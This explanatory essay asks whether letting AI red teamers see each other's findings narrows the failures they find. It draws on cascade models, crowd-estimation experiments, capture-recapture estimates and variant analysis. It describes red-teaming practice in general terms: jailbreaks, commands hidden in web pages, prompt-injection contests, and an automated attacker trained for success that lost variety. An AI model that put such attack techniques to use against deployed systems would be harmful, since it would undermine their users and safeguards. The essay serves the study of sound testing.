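# Does collaboration among adversarial testers narrow the failures they find?

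## What it means for testers to narrow their findings

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find out how it fails. The term comes from the US military, which by the 1960s used a "red team" to model the Soviet Union and a "blue team" to represent the United States, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Computer security adopted the practice, and AI developers now apply it to chatbots, image generators and AI agents (programs that act for a user, such as by sending email or editing code). Testers try to make these systems explain how to build a weapon, leak private data or obey a command hidden in a web page. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red teaming a recognised pillar of AI risk assessment.

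Organisations usually assign several testers to the same system and must decide what those testers may see of each other's work. Sharing a finding can give another tester an idea or save her from repeating someone else's search. It can also lead the whole group to concentrate on one area and miss failures elsewhere.

### Who the testers are and what they submit

The six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024 used three kinds of testers: hand-picked experts, crowds recruited online or at a live event, and language models prompted or trained to attack. The crowds can be large. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people took part in a two-day attack on OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024). That autumn, 457 people enrolled in a pilot exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards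 and Technology, where one task was to get a meal-planning system to give harmful advice about food (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 2025).

Most published methods now use automated attackers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 used automated attackers and 38 relied on people. Among the exercises for which they recorded how people worked, 14 had people work individually and five had them work in teams. The review sorts instructions along thirteen dimensions, from length to incentives, but none covers how much testers may see of each other's findings.

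A tester submits a *finding*, which is one reported instance of a failure, with the input that caused it. At DEF CON, a report contained prompts, the model's responses and an argument that the responses contradicted the model's published documentation. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Developers said they need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether two reports describe the same problem.

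### From findings to distinct failures

Suppose one tester gets a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock by asking it to play a burglar, and another succeeds by asking it to play a retired spy. These two findings probably reflect one weakness, that the model is less likely to refuse requests in role play. A *distinct failure* is a group of findings that share one underlying cause, counted once.

The number of distinct failures a group has found therefore depends on the rule for merging them. The easiest rule is to discard identical texts. The 2026 Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest, removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and target behaviour (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). Under this rule, changing one word of a successful attack produces a new entry, so a single trick can account for many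 entries. Merging by cause would leave far fewer.

Software testing gives a sense of the scale, because researchers there sometimes know the true causes. In fuzzing, a program bombards another program with altered inputs and keeps the ones that crash it. "Many inputs trigger one defect", as *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) puts it. Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025), in *GPTrace*, took 327,071 crashing inputs for 14 programs, all of which come from 50 known bugs, and tried four ways of merging them. Adding up their results across the programs gives these totals:

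| Merging rule | Groups |
|---|---|
| None: every crashing input counts | 327,071 |
| Identical stack trace (the list of functions running at the moment of the crash) | 1,213 |
| Similar traces and error reports, as a language model represents them | 75 |
| True causes | 50 |
| Similar paths through the program | 40 |
| Shared blocks of code linked to crashing | 28 |

In one program with a single bug, matching identical traces produced 121 groups. The two rules at the bottom of the table made the opposite error and grouped different bugs together. A method can also produce the right number of groups but put some crashes in the wrong ones. For a program called tiffcp, the language-model method made six groups for six bugs, but about 15% of the crashes were in a group dominated by another bug. *FirmReBugger* (2026) gives examples of both splitting one bug and merging different bugs in tests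 of firmware, the software built into devices.

A better test is available when engineers can repair the code. They fix the program for one crash, rerun the other crashes, and group together those that the fix also stops. *PatchIsland* (2026) uses this method. It works poorly for language models, because a model has no single line of code to repair and retraining changes its behaviour on many inputs at once. Tracing every cause by hand takes too long even for ordinary software, so *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that hunt for bugs, matches crash signatures instead, with the acknowledged risk of counting one defect several times.

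In studies of sharing, a rule that splits failures too finely can hide agreement between testers. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), AI models reproduced defects that another model had also triggered, and in 15 of 38 cases the stack trace differed although the defect was the same. Matching by stack trace would have wrongly counted those 15 cases as new bugs. A fair comparison between testers who share and testers who don't has to apply the same merging rule to both.

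### Coverage and independence

*Coverage* is the share of a system's distinct failures that the whole group of testers has found. Kennedy and colleagues treat it as the primary aim of AI red teaming and describe it as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". Nobody knows how many failures a real AI system has, so nobody can calculate coverage exactly. But when two groups attack the same system, the one that finds more distinct failures has higher coverage, because the total is the same for both. Researchers can also plant bugs in a program and count how many the testers find.

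Adding testers raises coverage only so far as they succeed where others fail. The simplest case is *independence*, in which one tester's finding or missing a failure does not change the chance that another finds it. The chance that everybody misses the failure is then the product of the individual chances of missing it, and the chance that somebody finds it is whatever remains:

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

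Here p₁ is the first tester's chance of finding the failure, p₂ the second tester's, and so on for n testers. Suppose four testers each have a 0.30 chance. If they search independently, all four miss with probability 0.70⁴, or about 0.24, so the group finds the failure with probability 0.76. If they search identically, they all succeed or all fail, so the group's probability is 0.30, the same as one tester's.

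Across 100 such failures, either group would produce 120 findings on average, 30 from each tester. The independent group would find about 76 distinct failures, and the identical group only 30. Testers who divided the search to avoid overlap could do better still, in principle finding all 100.

The formula applies to one failure at a time, and averaging the chances across failures before using it overestimates how many the testers will find together. Suppose that half of the 100 failures are easy, with each tester having a 0.60 chance of finding each one, and that nobody has any chance of finding the other half. Each tester still finds 30 on average, but four independent testers together now find about 49 instead of 76. Their findings overlap heavily even though none of them has seen the others' work, so agreement between testers is weak evidence that they have influenced each other.

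### Overlap is not the same as narrowing

*Overlap* is the extent to which different testers find the same failures. It appears in the records as *duplicates*, which are reports of a flaw that someone else has already reported. Duplicates are easy to count and tiresome to read, so organisers have reason to want fewer of them. *Narrowing* is a loss of coverage, at equal effort, because testers' searches have become more alike. Narrowing can increase while overlap falls, or the reverse.

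In an invented example, a group of testers works separately for a week and files 60 reports, which cover 30 distinct failures. A second group of equal skill spends the same hours on the same system with a shared list of findings, and files 36 reports covering 27 distinct failures. Duplicates fall from half of all reports to a quarter, and staff have 24 fewer reports to read. An organiser who watched only the duplicate rate would call the list a success, but the second group found three fewer distinct failures. If the system has 40 failures in all, coverage drops from 75% to 67.5%.

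The duplicate rate is misleading here because testers don't file failures they can see are already on the list. They may all be concentrating on the same few weaknesses but filing few duplicates.

Losing three failures would not by itself prove narrowing. The loss could be luck, or the second group may have spent a day reading the list instead of searching, which is a drawback of sharing but not narrowing. To establish narrowing, an experimenter would have to repeat the comparison and look at where the testers searched.

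Overlap can also rise while coverage improves. If sharing teaches each of the four independent testers enough to raise their chance of finding a given failure from 0.30 to 0.40, and their searches stay independent, they now find about 87 out of 100 failures, up from 76, while duplicates grow from 37% of findings to 46%. Sharing improves coverage when the added skill outweighs the lost independence. If the four ended up searching identically, each one's chance would have to rise from 0.30 to 0.76 just to find as many failures as before.

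### Why searches become alike

Testers' searches can converge through copying, fixation, common rewards, common instructions and common tools. Only copying and fixation need sight of another tester's finding.

Copying is choosing to reuse an attack that worked for a colleague, or to move to an area where others are succeeding. Choosing where to search because others have searched or succeeded there is also called *herding*, and it can be sensible for a tester who is paid per success. *Fixation* is difficulty thinking of alternatives after seeing an example, and it can affect people who are trying to be original.

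Rewards can narrow findings even among testers who never meet. At DEF CON in 2024, the judges introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. McGregor and colleagues recall that the smaller bounty "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) that testers could mass-produce, and that the judges stopped paying it for jailbreaks by the end of the first day. Time limits can have a similar effect. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues surveyed in 2024, some testers with limited time kept returning to the same area of risk because it was easy to get harmful outputs there.

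AI attackers respond to rewards in much the same way. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an AI attacker in three separate runs, with a reward of one for a successful attack and zero otherwise. After training, the attackers retained only 61–63% of the original variety among their attacks on a given target behaviour. Their attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that produce the intended failure, rose by 58 to 81 percentage points against the untrained defender. Tava measured variety by how much the attacks differ in meaning, which is a reasonable proxy for breadth of search but doesn't count distinct failures. The result still shows that a rising success rate doesn't guarantee a broad search.

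Instructions limit what testers look for before they start. In their 2026 simulations, Feffer and colleagues gave one AI attacker 45 versions of its instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). They conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision", since an exercise cannot rule out harms that nobody was told to look for. The simulations measured whether attacks succeeded, not how many distinct failures they found, so they support that conclusion only indirectly, but the reasoning is sound. *Organization Matters* (2025), drawing on interviews with working red teamers, adds that shared lists of risk categories can turn from flexible guides into rigid scripts.

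Tools can narrow findings for a similar reason. *OpenRT* (2026) compares automated attack methods and reports that some produce almost the same prompt whatever the request, while others produce a wide range. Two testers who both use a tool that varies its prompts very little will find much the same things, even if they have never heard of each other.

Keeping testers apart can thus prevent copying and fixation, but shared rewards, instructions and tools still pull them towards similar failures. People disagree about whether and when testers should see each other's findings. Some think testers should stay apart throughout, because independent searches reach failures that one search repeated many times would miss. Others think everyone should see every finding as it comes in, so that testers can build on what works and avoid ground that others have covered. Advocates of *staged sharing* would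 have testers work apart first and see each other's findings only later or at intervals, hoping to search widely before the group starts learning from the results.

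## The case for keeping testers apart

Testers who work apart each act on their own idea of where a system is weak. Advocates of separation can cite three lines of research to argue that an organiser should keep those ideas independent. Economists have shown how people who see each other's choices can all follow a few who are mistaken. In estimation experiments, people's guesses became less varied when they saw one another's answers. Finally, an organiser can use a method biologists use for counting animals to estimate how many failures nobody has found, provided the testers have not copied each other.

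### How a few early choices can steer everyone

Suppose testers take turns choosing which of two areas of a chatbot to test, its medical advice or its handling of private data. One area has many more failures, but nobody knows which at first. Each tester wants to work in that area and has a private hint about which it is, such as a hunch from earlier work. Each hint has a two-in-three chance of being right. Testers can also see which areas earlier testers chose, but not why.

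Ana goes first and follows her hint, which points to medical advice. Ben can infer her hint from her choice. If his hint also points to medical advice, he joins her. If it points to private data, the two hints cancel out, and we assume he follows his own.

Carla chooses next. If Ana and Ben chose different areas, their hints cancel out and Carla follows her own, as Ana did. But if both chose medical advice, Carla knows of two hints in its favour. Even if her own hint points to private data, the odds are still two to one that medical advice is the richer area, so she goes there. Dev goes next and learns nothing from Carla's choice, because she would have made it with either hint. He weighs the same two hints against his own and also chooses medical advice, as does everyone after him.

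Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an *informational cascade*, in which each person does best to follow those who went before, regardless of her own information. Here the cascade begins as soon as one area leads by two.

One cascade in five settles on the poorer area. If the testers are grouped in pairs, both have correct hints with probability 4/9, which starts a correct cascade, and both have wrong hints with probability 1/9, which starts a wrong one. Otherwise their hints differ and the next pair starts afresh. Correct cascades are therefore four times as common as wrong ones. After ten testers, a cascade has begun in 98% of cases, and adding more testers won't correct it. If 101 testers pooled their hints and followed the majority, they would choose the wrong area less than once in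 a thousand times.

The one-in-five figure depends on what Ben does when he is undecided. Bikhchandani and colleagues have him toss a coin, which raises the share of wrong cascades to two in seven, because he sometimes joins Ana against his own hint and Carla cannot tell when he has.

For red teaming, the greater worry is that nobody looks in the richer area at all. If ten testers work apart and follow their own hints, the chance of this is (1/3)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000. If they can see each other's choices, it is one in nine, whether there are ten testers or a thousand, because two wrong hints at the start are enough to send everyone else to the poorer area. Even when a cascade is correct, almost everyone works in one area and the failures in the other go largely unexamined.

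Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reaches a similar result in a setting closer to search. People choose from a continuous line of options instead of two, and only one gives a reward. Some people receive a hint about which one it is, though the hint may be false. Everyone chooses in turn, seeing earlier choices but not the hints behind them, and the rewarded option is discovered only if somebody picks it. A large enough group is practically certain to include someone who picks it if people can't see each other's choices. If they can, there is a chance that nobody ever does, and adding people cannot reduce that chance below a certain level. That level is higher when the hints are less reliable.

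People in these models follow the crowd for sensible reasons. Banerjee gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B, when A is the slight favourite at 51%. Ninety-nine have private hints that B is better, but the one whose hint favours A chooses first. The second person's hint cancels out the first, so she goes by the 51% and picks A. Everyone else follows, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better. Banerjee calls this a *herd externality* because joining the crowd is sensible for each person, but those behind her can't learn her hint from her choice. He finds that people who don't yet know their place in the queue may all agree to stop the first few from seeing any choices. This supports separating testers at the start more strongly than separating them throughout.

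Unlike the people in these models, real testers also get feedback on their choices, which should make cascades rarer. Someone who spends an afternoon on medical questions and finds nothing learns something that her colleagues' choices could not tell her. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile because they rest on so little evidence, and that a small amount of new public information can overturn one. A new finding from the neglected area would be that kind of information. But testers get feedback only about the area they are searching, so if they have settled on the poorer area and it still yields a failure every hour or two, they have little reason to leave it.

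What testers see of each other's work also matters. In the cascade, they see where others went but not what those people knew. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a version in which everyone sees all the earlier hints, including those that people decided not to follow. In that version, a long enough run of contrary hints changes the crowd's direction. By the same reasoning, a leaderboard that lists only successes is riskier than shared notes that include hunches and failed attempts.

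In both models, an option that rewards one person rewards everyone who chooses it. Paying testers only for new failures gives them a reason to avoid areas that others are already testing, but paying by the hour or for every successful attack does not. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of three decades of this research, concludes that watching others can pool information efficiently or block learning completely. Testers who see each other's choices could therefore all miss the same area, but the theory can't establish how often they do.

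### What happens to guesses when people compare them

Experimenters have more often studied people who estimate a number than people who choose where to look. The case for independence here begins with an identity, which holds for any set of guesses:

squared error of the average guess = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. Since it can't be negative, the squared error of the mean guess is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. The more the guesses differ, the larger the gap between these two errors.

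Suppose four testers guess the success rate of an attack that actually succeeds 40% of the time. They guess 28%, 36%, 44% and 60%. Their squared errors are 144, 16, 16 and 400, which average 144. The mean guess is 42%, so its squared error is 4. The difference of 140 is the variance of the guesses.

If they then see each other's guesses and move halfway towards the mean, the guesses become 35, 39, 43 and 51. The mean is still 42 and its squared error still 4, but the average individual squared error falls from 144 to 39. The guesses are more alike, and the group estimate is no worse. If they all defer to the person who said 60 instead, the squared error of the group estimate rises to 400, and so does the average individual squared error.

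In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. Sitting in separate cubicles, the students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times in a row and earned money for answers close to the truth. They saw nobody else's answers for two of the questions, the group's average after each round for another two, and everyone's answers for the last two.

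Some guesses were many times too high, so the experimenters measured the group's accuracy by the geometric mean, which gives extreme values less weight. On the murder question, the true number was 198. The ordinary average of the first guesses was 838, and the geometric mean was 174.

When students could see other people's answers, their guesses converged sharply, but the group's error didn't fall significantly. The truth also moved towards the edge of the range, so a set of guesses that spanned it had to include about one more person on each side than in the groups without feedback. Meanwhile, the students grew more confident. An official who consulted such a group would hear a dozen similar, confident answers and might reasonably, but wrongly, take the agreement as a sign of accuracy.

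This supports separation less strongly than the title suggests. By the identity, if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. Seeing each other's answers therefore helped the students individually, though it improved the group average little or not at all.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola replied in 2017 with a larger experiment. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes it in full. They recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as estimating the calories in a plate of food from a photograph. Some worked alone. Others joined networks of 40 and, after each of the first two rounds, saw the average guess of the people they were linked to. Everyone in the decentralised networks had the same number of links. In the centralised networks, one randomly chosen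 person had far more links than anyone else.

In the decentralised networks, the spread of guesses (their standard deviation) shrank by 43% between the first round and the third, but the error of the average guess also fell by 10%, and individuals' errors fell by 23%. People who worked alone and revised their guesses reduced their own errors by only 3%, and their average did not improve significantly. The networks' gain seems to have come from accurate people drawing the others towards them. Those far from the truth changed their guesses more than those close to it, even after the experimenters allowed for how far each person was from her neighbours.

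The centralised networks did not reliably improve. When the central person's first guess pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the average fell by 43%, and when it pulled the group away from the truth, the error rose by 19%. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement that influence among equals can bring.

However, equal influence is not always best. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the two above. Groups did better with similar influence for everyone when first guesses were spread fairly evenly around their mean, but did better with unequal influence when a few guesses were extremely high. A plain average gives such a guess as much weight as any other, whereas a randomly placed influential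 member is unlikely to be the person who made it.

Individual accuracy improves more reliably than group accuracy. In *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, Pilgrim and Becker (2024) examined 2,236 trials from six papers and found that guesses drew closer together in 90% of them. In most settings, people who revised their guesses were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group's average had moved away from the truth. The exception was networks with one dominant member, where individuals in groups that got worse did no better than chance. For numerical estimates, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that people should stay apart.

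### Why an average is a poor guide to search

Red teamers sometimes make estimates, for instance when they rate how serious a failure is. An organiser who wants to know how much those ratings differ has good reason to collect them before the testers talk. But most of a tester's work is searching for failures, which doesn't produce estimates that can be averaged.

When a group averages its estimates, one guess of 10,000 murders pulls the mean away from everyone else's sensible answers unless another error happens to offset it. A tester who searches an area with no failures wastes her own time but doesn't affect what others find. A failure counts as found if one person finds it, even if 39 others miss it. Searchers therefore benefit from variety under weaker conditions than estimators do, because their mistakes don't have to cancel out.

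The same difference limits what the optimistic results can show. In the decentralised networks, 40 people improved their estimate by moving towards a better shared answer. If 40 testers moved towards the area of a chatbot that produced the most failures, each might find more failures while the group might cover less of the system. Coverage could rise or fall even when the average estimate becomes more accurate.

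The convergence itself does carry over to testers, with some caution. Participants in these experiments were anonymous, had no reason to please anyone and earned money only for accuracy, yet seeing a few numbers still cut the spread of their guesses by more than two-fifths. It would be surprising if testers who read each other's successful attacks did not converge too. But a tester who wants new failures has a reason to avoid answers that others have given, which someone estimating calories does not. Experiments in which people hunt for a hidden prize after seeing the value of another prize are a closer match.

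### Estimating what nobody has found

Keeping testers apart also helps an organiser estimate how many failures are still unfound, whether or not it raises coverage. If the testers worked independently, the organiser can base the estimate on how much their findings overlap.

The method, called *capture-recapture*, comes from wildlife research. A biologist who wants to know how many fish live in a lake catches some, marks them and puts them back. Later she makes a second catch and counts the marked fish. If two-fifths of the second catch are marked, she infers that the first catch was about two-fifths of all the fish.

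Testers can play the part of the two catches. Let the first tester find n₁ distinct failures and the second n₂, with m failures in common, and let N be the unknown total. If the second tester is as likely to find a failure that the first has found as one that the first has missed, the share of the first tester's failures that she finds should be close to her share of all failures:

m / n₁ = n₂ / N, and therefore N = n₁ × n₂ / m

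Suppose the first tester finds 30 failures, the second finds 40, and 12 are common to both. The second tester found 12 of the first tester's 30, or 40%. If she also found 40% of all the failures, there are about 100 in total. Together they found 30 + 40 − 12 = 58 distinct failures, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

Now suppose that the system has 100 failures but the second tester has seen the first one's list and reproduced some of its entries. She still reports 40 failures, but 24 of them are also on the first list. The formula now gives a total of 50. The two have found 46 distinct failures, fewer than they would have found without copying, and the estimate suggests that only four remain when there are actually 54.

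Sharing can also make the estimate too high. If the second tester uses the list to avoid failures the first has found, the overlap shrinks. The table compares the three cases, each with 100 failures in the system, of which one tester found 30 and the other 40.

| The second tester | Failures in common | Distinct failures found | Estimated total | Seem to remain | Really remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
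| Works independently | 12 | 58 | 100 | 42 | 42 |
| Copies from the list | 24 | 46 | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| Uses the list to avoid duplicates | 6 | 64 | 200 | 136 | 36 |

Avoiding duplicates improves coverage, and the tester who does it finds the most new failures of the three. But the organiser can no longer tell how many failures remain undiscovered. If the testers avoid every duplicate, m is zero and the formula gives no answer.

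The merging rule affects the estimate too. An organiser who misses half of the 12 matches, because the two testers worded their attacks differently, would also arrive at 200. The formula assumes that the set of failures stays fixed. If the developer patches the chatbot between the two testers' sessions, the testers are sampling from different sets of failures.

### What happened when software engineers tried it

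Software engineers have used capture-recapture in *inspections*, in which several people read the same document or code and list its defects. According to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, Eick and colleagues introduced the method to inspections to predict how many defects remained after software design reviews. A manager could use that prediction to decide whether a document needed another inspection.

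*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several of these models on real inspections of requirements documents, which set out what a program should do. The estimates tended to be lower than the actual number of defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the estimates could be substantially too low.

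One likely reason is that inspectors who have never spoken still find the same obvious defects, and the formula estimates fewer remaining defects when findings overlap more. In the earlier example of 100 failures, each tester had a 0.60 chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and no chance of finding the rest. Two independent testers find about 30 each, and about 18 are the same. The formula gives 30 × 30 / 18 = 50, which covers the easy failures but omits the 50 that neither tester could find.

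When the testers find the same failures easy or hard, the size of this error follows a simple rule. If c is the standard deviation of the failures' chances of discovery divided by their mean, the estimate comes out at about

N / (1 + c²)

In the example, the chances are 0.60 and 0, with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so c is 1 and the estimate is half the true total. If the chances were 0.45 and 0.15, c would be 0.5 and the estimate would be 80 when the true total is 100.

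Testers with different specialities can produce the opposite error. If a chemist and a privacy lawyer attack the same chatbot, each may easily find failures the other would miss. Because they will find few of the same failures, the formula will overestimate the total.

Statisticians have developed versions that allow for some of this. Briand and colleagues compared models in which inspectors differ in skill, defects differ in how hard they are to find, or both. They recommend a model that allows for differences between defects, used with a formula called the *jackknife*. The formula takes the number of distinct defects found and adds an allowance for those that only one inspector found, because many such defects suggest that everyone missed many more. With four inspectors, the simplest jackknife adds three-quarters of the number of defects that only one inspector found.

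For inspections with only two people, el Emam and Laitenberger favour a model that allows for differences in the inspectors' ability. They report that it leads to better decisions than never inspecting a document again, though that default is a fairly weak baseline. A simpler option may be to ask inspectors to estimate what share of the defects they have found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which the median error of such estimates was zero, but they object that a manager who relies on these judgements alone can't easily show how she reached her decision.

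None of these models allows for copying. Biologists have models for a similar problem, in which an animal caught once in a baited trap becomes more likely to be caught again. Likewise, once a failure is on a shared list, other testers become more likely to report it. Briand and colleagues left out the biologists' models, which depend on the order of the catches, because inspectors have no natural order. Testers who share a list do have one, so a careful log of who saw which finding, and when, might allow a correction, but keeping the testers apart is simpler.

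When independent testers have similar skills and the same instructions, the estimate will usually be too low, so an organiser can treat it as a rough minimum. An estimate of 42 remaining failures is therefore a good reason to continue testing, but an estimate of four may only mean that the testers have exhausted the easy failures, so it is a weak basis for stopping.

Keeping testers apart also makes a single duplicate finding informative. If two testers find the same failure without any contact, it is probably easy to find, and a hostile user may find it too, so the developer has a reason to fix it first. Outside a controlled exercise, it is hard to know whether testers had contact. In *Independent Discovery*, its guidance for people who handle reports of security flaws, CERT/CC warns that researchers talk to each other and "sometimes hunt in the same places". Even a casual remark that a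 product looks interesting can send others to search it. This is one reason that published rates of rediscovery, which range from about 2% to 22% depending on the software and the period, are hard to interpret.

Mistaking independent discovery for a leak can also do harm. Codenomicon and Google independently found the Heartbleed flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL at around the same time. When the second report arrived, the OpenSSL team suspected that news of the flaw had leaked, and it soon became public. CERT/CC argues that with better coordination, more of the fixes might have been ready by then. The organiser of a red-team exercise can avoid this uncertainty by controlling who sees what.

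An organiser need not keep every tester apart. Capture-recapture requires the lists being compared to be independent, but each list can come from a team. Twenty testers could work in five teams of four, sharing everything within their team and nothing outside it, and the organiser would still have five independent lists. If the members of one team copied each other, that team's list would be shorter, but the comparison between teams would remain valid.

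## The case for letting testers see every finding

Testers in teams of four already see everything their teammates find. Advocates of sharing would let all twenty testers see every finding. They expect this to save the time that separated testers spend on failures others have already found, and to expose failures that nobody would reach alone.

Testers who can't see each other's findings can waste considerable time on duplicates. In the earlier example, four independent testers each find 30 of a system's 100 failures. All 30 of the first tester's findings are new, but on average only 21 of the second's are, then about 15 of the third's and 10 of the fourth's. About two-thirds of the fourth tester's findings repeat a colleague's, and she has spent time discovering and writing up each one. If she had seen the others' lists, she could have dropped a known weakness as soon as she recognised it.

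Seeing every finding can also help testers choose what to test next. A chemist who works alone may feel obliged to spend a morning on privacy questions in case nobody else does. If she can see that two colleagues are already testing privacy and nobody has tested chemistry, she can spend that morning on chemistry, which she knows best.

### Building on partial discoveries

Some failures take several steps to reach. A tester trying to make an AI agent leak a customer's records may need one trick to make the agent treat her message as a command and another to get the data past a filter. If she knows only the first trick and a colleague knows only the second, neither has a failure to report until they talk.

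Suppose finding a failure takes two steps, each step takes a day, and a tester has a 20% chance of completing the next step on any given day. In two days, a tester working alone has a 4% chance of completing both steps (0.2 × 0.2), and the chance that at least one of four separated testers does so is 15%. If the four compare notes each evening, one person's success on the first day lets all of them attempt the second step. The chance that at least one of them completes a given step is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so the group has a 35% chance of completing both (0.59²). With three steps and three days, the chance of success is 3% for the separated testers and 21% for those who share.

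Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, tested this kind of search with a computer game. Students combined six basic resources into tools, and those tools into better ones, to build a totem pole. Even the simplest log for the pole required at least eight earlier inventions. The students had 45 minutes and played either alone or in groups of six, where each player could see what the others had invented and how. Only 18% of the solitary players built a totem, compared with 87% of the players in groups.

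Those percentages overstate the benefit of sharing, because a player who copied a teammate's totem counts as a success. If six solitary players each have an 18% chance, at least one of them will build a totem about 70% of the time. The scores, which were higher for more complex totems, are stronger evidence for sharing. The best of 60 solitary players scored 1,250, and 70% of the players in groups did at least as well. If the solitary players' scores were grouped into ten teams of six, nine teams would presumably have nobody at that level.

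In other groups, players saw their teammates' inventions but not the recipes. Of these, 65% built a totem, and the average score was 654, compared with 1,461 for players who also saw the recipes. Testers might likewise lose much of the benefit of sharing findings if a list describes failures but withholds the prompts.

However, not everyone had to see everything. Players in partly connected groups of six all built a totem, and their average score of 1,275 was close to that of the fully connected groups. The same two researchers later devised a game in which the best result required combining two separate lines of discovery. The partly connected groups were the only ones that managed it, according to *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*. These games support pooling partial discoveries much more than they support showing everyone everything at once.

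A shared discovery doesn't help a group much if nobody understands it. In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) had 1,243 people play the totem game. Some saw pictures of familiar objects such as stones and branches, while others saw abstract symbols that followed the same rules. Seeing teammates' inventions raised individual success in both versions. But groups that saw only symbols did not produce a wider range of inventions than simulated players who combined items at random. Yaman and colleagues explain that people can copy a recipe without understanding it, which improves their own score but adds nothing to what the group has found.

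People who attack language models are somewhere between these two conditions. They can see that a successful prompt relies on role play, for example, but they often can't tell why it worked when a similar one failed. A finding that includes the tester's explanation and the variations that didn't work gives colleagues more to build on than the prompt alone.

### From one flaw to its relatives

Security researchers routinely use a known flaw to look for others, a practice called *variant analysis*. They identify the underlying mistake, search for other places where programmers made it, and check whether the repair removes the cause. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) gives an idea of how much such a search might find. Google examined 41 flaws that attackers had exploited in 2022 before the software's makers had a fix. Seventeen of them (41%) were variants of flaws that were already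 public, up from 25% in 2020.

Whether a variant adds to coverage depends on its cause. If programmers made the same mistake in two places and repairing one leaves the other open, there are two distinct failures. If the variant is another way to exploit the same mistake, it counts once, though it may show the developer that a repair was too narrow. Google's figures include both kinds. They are evidence that known flaws often have undiscovered variants, but they don't show how attackers found those variants or whether searching for them is the best use of testers' time.

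Sometimes one finding has clearly led to the next. In December 2025, React (2025), which makes a popular toolkit for building web pages, announced further flaws in code it had recently repaired. Its developers explained that after a serious flaw is disclosed, researchers commonly examine the neighbouring code and try to get around the repair. The same had happened after the disclosure of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program.

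AI testers can work this way too. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described how the model Claude Opus 4.6 searched for flaws in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. Fuzzing and then direct analysis of the code produced no significant results. The model next read the code's change history, found an old security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function. One of them lacked the fix, and the model built a file that crashed the program. The old finding was useful because the record showed exactly what the programmers had changed.

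Attackers of language models have fewer such records, but they have long learned from each other. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Many took ideas from prompts others had posted on Twitter, Reddit and chat groups, then altered them. One professional team began with a framework from academic research, but for its next targets it started again and built its tools much as Twitter users did. Inie and colleagues catalogued 35 techniques and described the activity as a team effort, even among people who belonged to no team.

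The interviews can't show whether these people would have found less on their own. The researchers first approached those who posted most, then asked them for other names, which favours people who like to share. Most of those interviewed kept no orderly record of their own prompts, and much of what the community knew was in scattered screenshots. Members could see much of each other's work, but they had no board showing which areas were still untested.

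### Whether many eyes need to see each other's work

Open-source programmers, who publish their code for anyone to read, have a slogan, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," from *Release Early, Release Often*, Eric Raymond's essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system. Raymond argued that every additional user strains a program in a different way, so a bug that baffles most people will be obvious to someone. He thought duplicated work was seldom a problem, partly because users differ and partly because Linux's frequent releases spread repairs quickly. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, argued in an email quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) that private reporting worsens duplication because reporters can't see each other's reports.

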